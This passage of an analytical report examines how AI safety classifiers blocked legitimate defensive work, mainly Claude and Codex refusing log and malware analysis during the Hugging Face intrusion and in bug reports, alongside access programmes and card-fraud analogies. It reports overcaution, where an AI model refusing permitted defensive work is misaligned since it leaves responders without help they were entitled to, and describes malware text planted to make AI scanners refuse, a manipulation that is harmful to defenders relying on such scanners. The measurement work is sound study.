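The first post doesn't name the models that refused. Willison guessed that they were Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Telkom University's *AI Safety Regulations in the U.S. Could Give Hackers an Edge* (2026), a repost of an article from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, presumes the same but adds that Hugging Face's second post, a technical timeline from 27 July, names only Anthropic. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, the second post identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable and criticizes their safeguards for treating analyzing an exploit like launching one. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, a blog post that its author drafted with Claude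 and checked against the companies' disclosures, names the same two models.

There is good evidence that Anthropic's models refused, but only a guess that OpenAI's did. The Fable model must have been Fable 5, which Anthropic had relaunched with a stricter cybersecurity classifier less than two weeks before. Neither summary gives the version of Opus or specifies whether the responders chose it or reached it through Fable's fallback.

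### How much time the refusals cost

Several commentators write that the refusals delayed the response. *The Safety Penalty*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, states that the switch to GLM 5.2 "delayed their response" but gives no figure or source. *Refused at the Worst Moment*, from the security vendor Zenity, also says the safeguards slowed the defenders. A delay is plausible, since switching models during an incident takes some time, but Hugging Face's first post gives no figure for it.

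The later accounts don't show whether, or for how long, the refusals delayed the response. The technical timeline records the intruder's actions to the minute, but noze's detailed summary of it gives no time for the first block or the switch. The summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a review for heads of security, lists AI-assisted reconstruction among the measures that worked and mentions no delay. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, argues in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that the refusals deserve more attention than the break-in, but he gives no figure for any delay either.

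Hugging Face does admit to losing time for another reason. Onyx Digital Intelligence reports that the company's detection system connected the warning signs but didn't raise the alert's severity or wake the on-call team. Anyone who estimated the effect of the refusals by comparing this response with a faster one would wrongly attribute that delay to the safeguards.

The dates at least put an upper limit on the delay. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the refusals, the switch and the first round of analysis all fit into about four days. The delay was probably much shorter, because the team also had to do the analysis, make repairs and write the post in that time.

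"Hours instead of days" is no help in narrowing it further, because it compares GLM 5.2 with doing the work by hand. The cost of a refusal depends on how long the blocked model would have taken:

- Delay to the analysis = time from the first block to a working substitute + (analysis time with the substitute − analysis time with the blocked model).

None of these times is public. The part in brackets could be negative if the substitute was faster. Hugging Face also found an advantage in switching, because the attack data and the stolen credentials never left its own systems. A team that cares about this might have chosen its own model anyway, in which case the refusals would have delayed it only by the time spent trying the others.

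### Whether the refusals affected containment

A delay in analysing an attack doesn't necessarily delay its containment. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a forum post by skybrian, quotes Hugging Face's explanation of where its evidence came from. The responders recovered the intruder's own logs while they were acting to stop the intrusion, and later used them to reconstruct the attack. If those are the logs that the commercial models refused to read, the refusals came when the team was already cutting the intruder off, or later, and probably didn't give the intruder more time inside.

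Cutting off access is only part of containment, though, because stolen passwords and keys work until somebody revokes them. The blocked analysis mattered more for revoking them. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after decoding the intruder's messages with GLM 5.2. Before the decoding, the team couldn't have had a full list of what to revoke.

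Hugging Face reduced its dependence on that list by replacing credentials as a precaution, including some it had no evidence of losing. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee attributes the rebuilding to stray test code that the responders couldn't tell from real malware, and nothing connects it to the refusals. But a team that is refused help may take similar precautions, containing the intrusion on time by shutting down or replacing far more than it needed to. Measuring only delay would miss that loss.

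### The policy, the remedy and Hugging Face's own conclusion

Anthropic's July policy for Fable's classifiers lists log and malware analysis as benign, so the blocks at Hugging Face look like false positives. The main reason for doubt is that the requests aren't public. If some of them asked a model to rebuild a working exploit from its fragments, they would closely resemble exploit development, which Anthropic intends to block for general users. A reviewer who read a few dozen of the blocked requests could probably determine whether they were false positives.

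On 21 July, eight days after the intruder's last recorded action, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun its reconstruction before the two companies' teams connected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to. The access may well help in the next incident, but it came too late for this one and doesn't loosen the safeguards on Claude.

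Hugging Face shared its experience with the providers and advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. It also wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Lee counts only a model that the team has already tested as a fallback, not a process for requesting exceptions.

The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that safeguards can hinder a defender in an emergency, but almost no evidence about how well they stop attackers, because the intruder didn't have to get past a commercial product's safeguards. OpenAI had run its models without the usual classifiers, and with fewer refusals, to measure their full ability. Talos draws the stronger conclusion that safeguards restrain defenders and leave attackers free. Hugging Face's first post suggests the same, but at that time the company knew only that its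 attacker was following no usage policy, and it suspected a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one.

### Two cases with thinner records

In a less urgent case, Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng's team asked two coding tools for a security review of OpenWorker, the team's own open-source AI agent. The tools were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Ng recounts in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) that one stopped early and the other tried to hand the work to a less capable model. The team finished the review with two open models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

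There was no active intruder, so the blocks presumably wasted some hours of a developer's time. They also differed in kind from those at Hugging Face. Anthropic mostly meant to block vulnerability discovery on Fable 5, so Fable probably blocked this legitimate work as intended. Codex did what Ng calls a decent job of mapping possible lines of attack, then refused to continue. Recording this only as "refused" wouldn't distinguish it from a refusal at the start, which usually wastes less work.

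The second case is the breach of OpenCode, a widely used platform for AI coding agents. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reports that an intruder got into one of its services on the night of 16 October 2026. Software teams use that service to share access to commercial AI models, and the intruder may have obtained the keys they had stored there. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of the service's users. Each affected team then had to handle a small incident of its own by replacing keys and searching usage records for signs of theft.

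People now give much of that work to an AI model. Poireault's report covers the breach and the recommended repairs, but not whether OpenCode or its customers used AI to respond, or whether any model refused or changed its behaviour partway through, so the breach can't be counted as a case either with or without refusals. Most incident reports probably have the same gap, since few people would think to write down that a tool worked.

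### What an incident record needs

The gaps in these cases suggest what responders should write down. The table applies the resulting form to Hugging Face.

| Field | What to record | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, settings, and any access programme the team belongs to | Claude Opus and Fable; no version given for Opus |
| Time of first block | Date and time, and the task under way | Log analysis; time not given |
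| Requests blocked | Number blocked and number sent, by task, with samples | Not given |
| Time to a working substitute | From the first block to the first usable answer by other means | Not given; at most about four days |
| Work left undone | Tasks dropped or finished less thoroughly | None reported |
| Effect on containment | Which steps waited for a blocked answer, for how long, and any extra precautions taken instead | Not given; probably none on cutting off the intruder |
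| Other causes of delay | Anything else that held up the response | An alert that didn't wake the on-call team |

The first field should include the model's settings because they can change the result. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* describes a test of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work, in which higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked responses. Two teams using the same model in the same week could therefore get quite different results if their settings differed.

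An incident report should give the number of requests sent as well as the number blocked. It should also count the separate tasks that stopped, because an automated pipeline may resend one blocked request dozens of times.

An invented incident shows how the time fields relate to each other. A team starts analysing a break-in at 9:00 with a commercial model, which helps until 11:00 and then blocks every request. At that point the team still needs 40 minutes of analysis to learn which accounts to close.

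| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | First block |
| 11:45 | The team gives up rewording its requests |
| 13:30 | An open model on the team's own machines gives its first usable answer |
| 14:00 | The open model has caught up with the work done by 11:00 |
| 14:40 | The team knows which accounts to close, and closes them |

The time to a working substitute is two and a half hours. The delay to containment is three hours, measured from 11:40, when the team would have closed the accounts with the model's help. The extra half hour was spent repeating work. If the team had closed every account at 11:15 as a precaution, containment would have come 25 minutes sooner than with the model's help, but employees would have been unable to log in that day. The record needs to include both the delay and the precaution so that the two versions of the incident can be compared.

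Few responders will fill in a form while an intruder is in the network, but software can record much of the information. Talos suggests a gateway that detects refusals and passes the blocked requests to a model under the organisation's control. Such a gateway could also record the time of each block and of the substitute model's first answer. It couldn't identify which containment steps were waiting for that answer, so someone would have to add them from the incident timeline within a day or two, while the team still remembers.

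### Why published cases are a biased sample

Even with complete records, published cases wouldn't show how often safeguards hinder responders, because a refusal makes an incident more worth writing about. Suppose that in one year 1,000 teams use commercial models to respond to intrusions, and safeguards block 100 of them. Refusals would then probably appear in more than 10% of the published cases.

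- If one in ten of the blocked teams publishes the fact, there are 10 reports of refusals.
- If one in a hundred of the other 900 mentions that the model worked, there are 9 reports of successful help.

Somebody who read all 19 reports would conclude that safeguards block about half of all responders, when the true share is 10%.

The number of published cases, on the other hand, is almost certainly lower than the true number. Many companies would rather not discuss a breach, and some responders get a weakened answer without knowing that a safeguard was the cause. Teams that found no substitute lost the most, but their accounts would also be the least flattering to publish. Hugging Face had a better outcome to report because, as Talos points out, its business is hosting open models and it could start using one at short notice. Most organisations can't do that, so the time to a working substitute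 in this one famous case is likely to be shorter than usual.

The interests of those reporting also matter. Hugging Face's business rests on open models, Ng was promoting an open tool that his team had just released, and Talos argues that organisations should control their own safeguards. These interests don't make their facts wrong, and Hugging Face's refusal to blame safeguards as such counts in its favour. But they do have a reason to publish cases that support their views, whereas a security team that was blocked for an hour and didn't much mind has no such reason to report it.

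The same filter may explain why all these cases come from software companies. If a toxicologist at a poison centre lost twenty minutes because a safeguard passed her question to a weaker model, her profession would have no custom of publishing incident reports, and patient confidentiality might prevent her from publishing one. The form would suit her incident if it recorded a delayed treatment instead of a delayed containment measure.

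Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing incidents before anyone knows whether a safeguard interfered. A firm that responds to intrusions for many clients could complete the form for every job, writing "none" where there was no block, and publish the totals without naming anyone. Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told IEEE Spectrum that he would like a national dashboard of AI cyberattacks. Researchers could follow up the incidents listed there regardless of what the responders had chosen to publish. Teams can also collect data from rehearsals by replaying their last ten incidents through their current model and recording every block and delay. Rehearsals lack the pressure of a real emergency, but they let a team find out beforehand whether it needs a substitute.

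## What professionals report: complaints, workarounds and waits for access

Most professionals who lose time to a safeguard have no break-in to write up, but some complain on bug trackers, forums and blogs. Their accounts often include details that an AI company's logs lack, such as why the person needed the answer and what they did after the block. These accounts don't show how many other people had the same problem.

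### Bug reports about Codex and Claude Code

Users filed at least ten substantial reports of false positives in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, between April and July 2026, according to Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, which names eight of them. One user was doing routine maintenance on code stored on their own machine, and another was doing ordinary systems administration. A third wrote that the classifiers for GPT-5.6 had made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive security work.

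Reports like these give the company a session to look up and are good evidence that a kind of work runs into trouble, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Vaughan names four complaints from between 19 May and 11 July, when item numbers on the Codex tracker rose from 23,381 to 32,468. Four out of about 9,000 items is not a reliable measure of how common complaints are, because Vaughan was choosing examples, and many of the items are probably proposed code changes, which GitHub, the site that hosts the tracker, numbers in the same sequence as bug reports. The tracker also misses developers who give up on Codex without filing a report.

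Vaughan also observes that the complaints come disproportionately from people in security and infrastructure. That fits the results of the tests on security prompts, but these people may also be quicker to recognise a false positive and more likely to know where to report it. Vaughan writes that OpenAI has said the volume of feedback influences which classifiers it retunes first. If so, a profession that rarely files bug reports may wait longer for fixes.

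Complaints are more informative when they follow a dated change to the software. Codex has an automatic reviewer, Guardian, that checks the agent's actions before they run. Vaughan reports that a version released on 9 July misclassified ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, and that OpenAI restored the old reviewer on 13 July. The number of users can't have changed much in four days, so a sudden rise in complaints would probably have come from the update. OpenAI confirms the rollback in its release note but mentions only "a prompting regression", so the description of the errors depends on Vaughan's account.

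Complaints about Claude Code have the same strengths and gaps. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer switched to open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) hosted in the EU. One of these, GLM 5.3, proved that the flaw was real, fixed it and checked the repair.

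The post doesn't include the blocked request, so a reader can't tell whether the block was a false positive. Anthropic tells users that they don't need special access to patch known issues, which suggests that it was. But Anthropic also says that they may need special access to validate exploits, which can mean attacking a flaw to prove that it is real. If Claude was trying to do that when the safeguard fired, the block was intended.

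Even a complaint that gives a rough rate is hard to use. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security apps says most prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 were blocked. The developer was working in Cursor, a code editor that gives access to several companies' models. "Most" describes one team's work over an unstated period, and nobody knows how many similar teams had no trouble.

### What a survey would need

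To estimate what share of a profession safeguards have affected, researchers have to choose whom to survey without knowing who was affected. They could draw names from a professional register, or pick hospitals at random and survey all the staff in one department. An open survey link on a security forum would attract mostly people with a grievance.

A survey's wording matters as much as its sample. Researchers should ask about one kind of event in a short period, such as "In the past five working days, did an AI tool refuse, stop or weaken any part of a work task?" They can then ask what the task was, what the person did next and how long it took to get a usable answer. If they instead ask "How often do safeguards obstruct your work?", they are assuming that safeguards do. People who don't use AI at work should stay in the sample, because some may have stopped after too many refusals. The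 researchers should also name the sponsor and publish every question.

Such a survey has to focus on a few occupations. If 20% of 400 respondents report an interruption, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If those 400 are split evenly among ten occupations, the margin for each grows to about 12 points. A general survey of professionals would therefore provide very little information about toxicologists, for example.

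Even a good survey would measure false positives and intended blocks together, since respondents seldom know which they met.

### Workarounds and what they change

| Workaround | How to count it | What the professional gains | What the professional risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older or weaker model | Share of sensitive tasks started on that model, compared with the same person's other tasks | Fewer interruptions, with no new supplier | Worse answers |
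| An open-weight model on the organisation's own machines | Requests on the organisation's server that follow a refusal elsewhere | Sensitive data stay in-house | Nobody outside watches for misuse; hardware and staff cost money |
| An open-weight model that another company hosts | Bills and network records | No hardware to buy | Data go to another company, which may add filters of its own |
| Work by hand | Tasks closed without AI after a refusal, and the hours they took | No new tool to approve | Delay, and tasks nobody has time for |

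Cisco Talos asserts that every refusal sends the analyst back to doing the work by hand, but Hugging Face, Andrew Ng's team and the product engineer all switched to open-weight models instead. Published cases probably exaggerate how common switching is, though, because people who went back to manual work have less to report.

The move to an older model is the easiest to miss, because the tasks never reach Fable. A company could look for it by comparing how often each person uses Fable for security tasks and for other work. If a team uses Fable for 80% of its ordinary programming but only 30% of its security tasks, the 50-point gap is a rough upper estimate of the share of security work the safeguards have diverted, since price and habit may explain part of it. Switching may not solve the problem either, because the product engineer complains that the older model still resists some defensive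 work.

Running an open-weight model in-house keeps sensitive data inside the organisation, as it did for Hugging Face, but removes a layer of protection. Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that sophisticated misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts, and that some of the cases it has seen involved stolen customer credentials. A team that runs its own model has to detect the use of stolen credentials, or a misbehaving agent, on its own.

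Talos warns that buying the necessary processors can take months. A hosting company can supply the hardware, but dedicated capacity is often scarce, and a shared service may impose the filters the team was trying to avoid. Talos also suggests that organisations in one industry pay for a shared model with their own rules. They would have to agree on those rules, and they would all need the model at once during an attack on the whole sector.

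### Keeping a refusal log

Talos advises security teams to start by auditing their own refusal rate, which it calls the most direct way to measure the "safety penalty". It gives no figures of its own. The advice is sound because a team knows things about its requests that the AI company doesn't, such as whether the system's owner had agreed to a test. But a team needs more than a single rate to decide what to do about the refusals.

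Suppose a team sends 2,000 requests in a month and safeguards block 120 of them, or 6%. The numbers are invented, but each cause is real.

| Cause of the block | Blocks | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The team has approved access but hasn't switched it on | 45 | The team's own administrator |
| The provider's policy blocks this work on purpose | 40 | The provider, through an access programme |
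| False positive | 20 | The provider, by improving the classifier |
| Text planted in malware to provoke a refusal | 15 | The team, by checking the file with conventional tools |

A supplier of open-weight models could truthfully cite the 6% as a reason to switch, but the team could remove more than a third of the blocks in an afternoon by changing a setting.

WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* describes a recent trick in which malware developers insert passages about weapons so that an AI scanner triggers its own safety filter and refuses to read the file. Such a refusal is a useful warning about the file, but a log that records only "refused" would not preserve that warning.

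To sort blocks by cause, the log should hold:

- every request, including those the model answered, with the kind of task;
- the model, its version, and whether the team's special access was on;
- what happened: a refusal, a block, a weaker model's answer or a pause;
- what the model was reading at the time, such as a typed question or a suspicious file;
- who authorised the work, and whether the provider's policy allows it;
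- what the person did next, and how long it took to get a usable answer.

Such a log is a target for attackers because it may contain attack code and clients' names. The team can keep the full text in a separate, restricted store and put only a reference number in the log.

Many of the people who publish or use refusal rates have an interest in the result. WWT, an IT services firm, recommends that organisations set up their own model. The security team may want a budget for new hardware. The AI company gains from a low rate. A team can make its figure more credible by publishing the count for each cause and asking somebody outside the team to reclassify a random sample of the blocks.

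### What access programmes offer and require

When safeguards block legitimate work by design, the official remedy is an access programme. These programmes also burden applicants, who must fill in forms, hand over documents and wait. Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program for security work and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has two levels, Blue and Red, and is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of security products.

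| Programme or tier | Who can apply | Published target for a reply | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Two days | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer | Testing of critical infrastructure; the most severe techniques |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | None | Activity prohibited in every tier, such as extortion |
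| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | None | The newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | None | Some specialised models need separate approval |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside firm, Persona, holds these images, and that Anthropic can view them but keeps no copies. An organisation must also give its registration number and attest to certain security controls.

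Red Team Access has much stricter requirements. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A penetration tester who works alone can't apply, even if every client has given written permission.

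Anthropic's programme covers only an organisation's own systems by default, so a testing firm that has been admitted needs a second approval to work for clients. If the published targets are met, the firm waits two weeks for the first decision and about one more week for the second. OpenAI doesn't allow firms to use Daybreak to serve outside customers and refers those that want to do so to a partner programme.

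OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. For organisations, OpenAI's contract terms for Trusted Access also remove the usual limits on the customer's liability, and a cautious legal department could stop an application for that reason alone.

Approval doesn't necessarily take effect immediately. With OpenAI, an administrator must first enable the looser safeguards, and users of the Codex app must also turn on a switch. With Anthropic, an administrator usually has to assign the access to particular staff. Red Team Access allows 75 users. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds this limit loses the access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit, so a manager who adds colleagues during an emergency could cut off the whole team.

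Biologists had fewer options when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. The company had developed its life-sciences programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations. Approval for security work leaves the biology safeguards in place, so it doesn't help biologists.

OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". It offers the programme only to select institutions with OpenAI service agreements. In *Trusted access for biology research*, OpenAI also asks for proof of affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. An independent biologist would find these conditions hard to meet.

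### Why accounts of the wait disagree

WWT writes that some applicants to the two companies' security programmes say they were approved within one business day. One forum user says Anthropic verified them instantly. The product engineer expected to wait several business days, and Vaughan reports that multiple applicants to OpenAI's programme waited weeks.

These accounts can all be true, because they refer to different companies, tiers and months. Anthropic's target has changed repeatedly. It was two business days in the summer, according to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, and seven in an early October version of the programme's page. A later version listed the separate targets in the table.

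A company can also meet its response target before it makes a decision. In early October, Anthropic promised to send either a decision or a request for more information within the seven days. If it asks for another document on day six and decides three weeks later, it has met its target. Since a target is only an intention, a record of actual waits would be much better evidence, but individual accounts rarely include one. Fintable, a bank-data company, has published its approval letter, dated 2 September 2026, but says only that its founder applied "earlier this year".

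The end of the wait is just as uncertain. Customers who use Mythos through an outside cloud provider get access about five business days after approval. Others depend on an intermediary. The developer in *Cyber blocks* applied to Anthropic, which referred them to Cursor. Cursor replied that it was still working on the option and would offer it to enterprise teams first, so Anthropic's decision time would not have measured this developer's delay.

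Some applicants never get a clear answer. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the user whom Anthropic had verified instantly describes passing Persona's identity check for OpenAI, then being told that either OpenAI couldn't verify their identity or the account was ineligible, but not which. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user recorded the data that OpenAI's system sent to the browser, which listed them as eligible before the identity check and their verification as failed afterwards.

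Approved users can lose access too. In August 2026, OpenAI apologised for a technical error in its verification process. After the error, it had removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access and asked them to apply again. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) describes one of these users, who had used the access for more than a month and was then judged ineligible. OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals then. A later version of its help page allows another attempt in some cases, but support staff still can't overturn a decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days.

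### Data retention as a price of access

Some organisations can't accept an access programme's data retention terms. Banks, law firms and hospitals often insist on zero data retention, under which an AI company discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. Anthropic wants to keep them to monitor for misuse. Its 30-day retention rule for Fable didn't affect individuals on consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

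The conditions have loosened. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded organisations with zero data retention. By the summer, they could set up a separate workspace with storage turned on. Since October, organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos have been able to keep that exemption inside the programme for internal work. The product engineer's complaint in November that applicants forfeit any exemption was therefore out of date for some organisations.

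It may still hold for people who reach Claude through another company's product. According to Cursor's June documentation, reproduced in Tech Dev Notes (2026), Anthropic sets the privacy policy for models with looser cyber safeguards, and zero data retention is off for requests to those models. OpenAI treats access to looser safeguards and zero data retention separately. Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, but a customer that already has it may be able to keep it.

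Anthropic's planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, leaves the data with the customer and sends the customer any alerts from the automated monitoring, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then needs staff to review the alerts. The customer also pays its cloud provider for storage. A full account of the burden safeguards place on professionals should include those hours and bills, which a count of blocked requests would miss.

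### Measuring an access programme

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Time to decision | Time from submission to approval or rejection, at the median and the 95th percentile, including open cases |
| Time to working access | Time from submission to the first request answered under the looser safeguards |
| Rejection rate | Applicants rejected ÷ applicants who received a decision |
| Dropout rate | Applicants who never finish ÷ applicants who start |
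| Block rate after approval | Interventions on approved work ÷ all requests for approved work |
| Loss of access | Approved users who lose access ÷ all approved users, with reasons |

The company should count applicants rather than applications, because somebody who fails once and succeeds a week later would otherwise appear as both a rejection and an approval. The wait it reports should include the time taken by requests for more documents.

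A high rejection rate may mean the company is keeping out impostors or turning away real defenders. Anthropic says it expects to decline some eligible applications by mistake. To find out how many, it could give a random sample of rejected applications to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision. The reviewer should also check a sample of approvals, because a programme could avoid wrongful rejections by admitting everybody.

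None of this covers people who never apply. Suppose that safeguards block the legitimate work of 1,000 professionals.

- 400 start an application, and 100 of them drop out.
- The company approves 240 of the other 300 and rejects 60.
- 200 of the approved applicants get their access working.

The company could report an approval rate of 80% even though only 20% of the affected professionals have working access. To find the 800 without it, the company could ask a random sample of the users it blocks whether they applied and, if not, whether the documents, the data terms or something else put them off.

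The block rate after approval matters because both companies warn that blocks can continue. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), the letter that Fintable received, lifts default blocks on basic penetration testing and similar work, but only for the uses described in the application. It gives approved users a form for reporting false positives, but the number of reports would understate the problem for the same reason that bug reports do.

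A simple comparison of block rates before and after approval can also mislead, because approved users send riskier requests. Suppose a team used to send 1,000 defensive requests a month, of which safeguards blocked 100. After approval, safeguards block only 20 of the same 1,000 requests, but the team also sends 500 requests for penetration tests, of which 100 are blocked. Its monthly blocks have risen from 100 to 120, and its overall block rate has fallen only from 10% to 8%, even though the rate on the original work has fallen to 2%. A company can separate the effect of looser safeguards from the effect of riskier work by running a fixed set of requests under both levels of safeguards and reporting the newly allowed work separately.

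## How card-fraud systems count wrongly declined payments

Banks and online shops block payments they suspect are fraudulent, then struggle to find out which blocks were mistakes. The payments industry calls these mistakes false declines and has several ways of estimating them. The most reliable is the hold-out, which AI companies could use for some kinds of request.

### Why nobody learns the truth about a declined payment

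When a customer pays online, a model scores the payment for its risk of fraud. The payments company Stripe's model considers details such as whether the buyer's internet address is in the country that issued the card, according to Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. In his examples, Stripe blocks every payment that scores above 50. Companies can also ask the customer for more proof of identity or pass the case to a fraud investigator, according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), which describes fraud detection from inside Booking.com.

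The payer's bank can still decline a payment that passes the shop's fraud check. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA, says the payer's bank always makes the final decision on a card payment. A shop that counts only the payments it blocks itself will therefore miss some false declines.

If everyone approves a payment, the company usually learns whether it was fraudulent, because cardholders dispute purchases they didn't make. Stripe allows 60 days for disputes to arrive. A blocked payment never reaches a statement, so the company is left with what Tax and colleagues call "merely a suspicion". *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a fraud system with this gap in its records and reports that the system's apparent false positive rate could differ from its real one.

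### What customers do after a decline

*The State of False Declines in E-Commerce*, by ClearSale, a company that sells fraud screening, recommends watching for second payment attempts and contacting customers. These and similar clues are easy to collect, but each can mislead.

| Clue | Why it suggests a false decline | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same card works minutes later | The system reversed its own decision | The approval may be the mistake |
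| The customer confirms the payment | The cardholder knows who made it | Many people never reply, and a thief may control the phone |
| A second card works | The buyer still wants the goods | Thieves often have several cards |
| The account behaves normally for months | Nobody reports a theft | A customer who cancels the card leaves nothing to observe |

An attempt with a second card after a decline is particularly hard to interpret, because someone who tries one card after another could be an annoyed shopper or a criminal. Manapat explains that stolen card numbers sell for about $5 to $20 each and that a thief might buy a hundred. An AI company has the same difficulty interpreting a reworded request that goes through, since attackers reword their requests too.

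### Letting a random few through

In a hold-out, the company lets a small random share of the payments it would have blocked go through, then waits to see which ones cardholders dispute. Manapat illustrates this with invented numbers. Stripe processes a million payments, of which 100,000 score above 50. It releases 5% of those, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraud and 1,000 legitimate. Each released payment stands for 20 flagged ones:

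- Legitimate payments flagged: 1,000 × 20 = 20,000.
- Fraudulent payments flagged: 4,000 × 20 = 80,000.
- Precision: 80,000 out of 100,000, or 80%.

Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through, so the model caught 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. The other 890,000 payments that scored below 50 were legitimate, so the model wrongly declined 20,000 of 910,000 legitimate payments, a false positive rate of 2.2%.

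The estimate is unbiased because flagged payments are released purely at random. On average, the released payments resemble all the flagged ones, even in ways nobody recorded. Retries and confirmations lack this property because the customer chooses whether to make them. A single sample can still differ from the full set by chance, but with 5,000 releases the 95% interval for the number of wrongly flagged payments is fairly narrow, at about 18,900 to 21,100.

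This method lets through 4,000 frauds that Stripe could have stopped, which would cost $200,000 at a hypothetical $50 each. To spend less, Stripe can release more of the payments that score just above 50, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those that score near 100. Each released payment is then weighted by one divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a 1% chance counts as 100. But this makes the estimate for the highest scores rough, because one odd payment can count as thousands. Manapat suggests setting a monthly budget, such as $10,000, for fraud that the company allows on purpose.

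Disputes are also an imperfect record of fraud. A theft that the cardholder never notices counts as a legitimate payment, and a legitimate payment counts as fraud if the customer falsely disputes it. If the bank declines a payment that Stripe has released, there is no outcome to record.

Companies that skip the hold-out can also make their next model worse. In Manapat's example, a model trained a year after the first did much worse because the first had blocked much of the fraud it needed to learn from. Insurers run a similar risk when they investigate only the most suspicious claims, according to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), which recommends choosing claims partly at random. An insurer can investigate a claim without paying it, much as an AI company can have someone read a blocked request without answering it. These checks take staff time, and their results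 go out of date as fraud changes. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) therefore considers both the age of the evidence and the reviewers' workload.

### Fewer false declines at a higher cost

A model can wrongly flag far fewer payments and still cost the bank more. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) found this in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, when they compared a new model with the Spanish bank BBVA's existing system on 1.85 million past payments. The new model used each card's history, such as its average purchase, as well as the details of the payment. The researchers set its threshold to catch about 89% of frauds.

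| System | Legitimate payments flagged | Cost of flagging them | Cost of missed fraud | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | €319,422 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model, all payments treated alike | 53,592 | €39,342 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, large payments given more weight | 133,254 | €183,503 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

When the new model treated all payments alike, regardless of amount, it flagged 81% fewer legitimate ones than BBVA's system, but the total cost was 53% higher. It missed only about 500 more frauds, but the frauds it missed averaged €122, compared with €26 for BBVA's system. The researchers then multiplied each payment's estimated probability of fraud by its amount before applying a threshold. That version flagged 54% fewer legitimate payments than BBVA's system and cut the total cost by 43%, so choosing a model by false positives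 alone would have meant choosing the most expensive one.

These results come from old records, and the researchers left a live test and the effect on customer loyalty for later. BBVA's system flagged about 16% of the legitimate payments on the cards in the comparison, but every one of those cards had had at least one fraud, so the figure is no guide to what an ordinary customer experiences. The researchers also couldn't match about 11,000 reports of card fraud to a payment, so some of the payments they counted as legitimate may have been fraudulent.

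*Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information* (2018) describes a field test on Microsoft's transactions of a system that approved each payment, rejected it or sent it to a person. The results suggested that Microsoft could raise its profit by approving fewer fraudulent payments and rejecting fewer legitimate ones.

### Whose loss the model counts

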